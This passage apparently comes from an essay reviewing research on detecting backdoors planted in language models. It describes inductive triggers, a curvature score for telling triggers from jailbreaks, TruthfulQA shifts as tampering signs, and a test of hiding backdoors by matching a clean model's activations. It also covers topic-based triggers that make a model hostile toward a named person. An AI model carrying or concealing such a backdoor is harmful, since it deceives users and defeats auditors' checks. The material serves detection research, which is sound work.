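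A trigger can arise even when the training data contains no example of it. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes a study in which researchers trained a model on the good goals of the Terminator in the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the release year of the first film, the model adopted the bad Terminator's goals instead. The researchers call this an inductive backdoor because the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising.

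A backdoor that also responds to words other than its planted trigger is easier to detect, but its trigger is harder to identify. Suppose the attacker planted Biden as the trigger and Obama also activates the backdoor. An investigator whose list includes Obama but not Biden could still discover that something is wrong with the model, but might conclude that the attacker's trigger was Obama.

### A curvature score for telling triggers from jailbreaks

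Hughes and colleagues propose a second score to separate planted triggers from jailbreaks. It measures how strongly the feared behaviour depends on the weights that normally control it. They start with a number B for how strongly the behaviour appears in the activations:

B(θ, x) = h(θ, x) · d

Here θ stands for the weights in the last few layers, x for the input, h for the activations at one layer and position, and d for a direction associated with the behaviour, such as refusing. They then take a mixed second derivative:

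M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

The first derivative, ∂B/∂θ, measures how much B would change if the weights changed slightly. The mixed derivative, M, measures how that sensitivity changes with the input. For example, with a single weight and a single input number, B might equal θx, and M would be 1. If a trigger made the model bypass that weight, B would no longer depend on θ, and M would be 0.

In a real model M is an enormous matrix, so they compute only its largest singular value, σ₁, which is the greatest factor by which M can stretch an input change. The curvature score for a candidate c is the ratio

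ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

If σ₁ is 50 for a harmful request and falls to 10 when the investigator adds the candidate, ρ is 0.2. Hughes and colleagues expect a planted trigger to bypass the refusal mechanism, giving a low ratio. A jailbreak may weaken the refusal while the mechanism stays in use, so its ratio should be closer to 1.

In their results, most jailbreaks with an attack success rate of at least 30% had a ratio above 0.80, while the planted triggers generally fell below it. Keeping only candidates at or below 0.80 therefore removed most of the false leads. This evidence is limited because the plot shows the planted triggers as one point per model size, averaged over the attacks, and an average can hide individual triggers with ratios above 0.80. The description of the method also gives a threshold of 0.70, but the results use 0.80. If they chose 0.80 after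 seeing the data, the separation will look better than it would on new models.

In their companion post, Hughes and colleagues report that the curvature score, combined with a measure of refusal, recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both gradient searches. However, the 42% result came from scanning a list of candidates. The look-up ranked the trigger first in 50% of its settings, but the two tests may have used different models and lists.

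The score did not separate planted triggers from related names. The politicians' names had ratios between 0.14 and 0.22, far below either threshold, even though "Trump" and "Obama" were not planted triggers.

It is less clear why the score should work for toxic backdoors. A backdoor can stop refusals just by bypassing a mechanism, but it has to actively make the model hostile. For negative and hostile behaviour, Hughes and colleagues replace the refusal direction with a direction for that behaviour. But they find that the direction a backdoor uses often differs from the general direction for the same behaviour. When it does, the score could be measuring the wrong thing.

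### Signs of tampering without a trigger

The backdoors also changed the models' scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods from people and models. Accuracy differed from that of clean models trained on the same data by −7.5 to +10 percentage points. Backdoors that stopped refusals tended to lower it, while negative and hostile ones raised it. Scores on three tests of reasoning and common knowledge hardly changed. Hughes and colleagues don't explain the pattern, but a model trained to be negative may reject popular beliefs more often.

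They suggest that an unusual TruthfulQA score could flag tampering, but they measured the shifts against matched clean models, which their investigator doesn't have. The investigator could compare the suspect model with its public ancestor instead, but harmless fine-tuning could also move the score by several points.

Hughes and colleagues also trained some models to keep their internal activations on ordinary prompts close to those of a clean model, to see whether an attacker could hide a backdoor this way. Excluding the 8B models, backdoors meant to produce negative answers still worked about 68% of the time on average, and the models gave negative answers to only about 3% of ordinary prompts. Backdoors meant to stop refusals mostly failed. The 8B models became much worse at general tasks. Hughes and colleagues don't report how well their detectors did on the hidden backdoors. The look-up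 might not do much worse, since it depends on what the model writes when the trigger is present.

### Why a named person escapes token search

The trigger for the Musk backdoor is the topic of the conversation, so the look-up has no string to insert. Adding "Musk" to the end of a question about soup may not make the model discuss him. Hughes and colleagues call it the stealthiest attack in the benchmark because neither a token search nor an investigator who doesn't already suspect the target would find it.

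An investigator can work around this by asking the model about people instead of inserting tokens. Asking 20 questions about each of 2,000 well-known people takes 40,000 responses, about a ninetieth as many as the single-token look-up. Even in the 12B model, where the hostile backdoor was weakest, about 11 of the 20 answers about Musk should be hostile. The investigator would still have to check whether clean models are just as hostile about the same people.

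Quillmere would probably not be on the list, but if the hostility spread to better-known kettle makers, as the Biden trigger spread to other politicians, testing one of their names might reveal it. ToxScreen's results don't show whether hostility spreads this way. The training data for the Musk backdoor included neutral answers to questions about other subjects, which should discourage spread, and the judge scored only hostility towards Musk.
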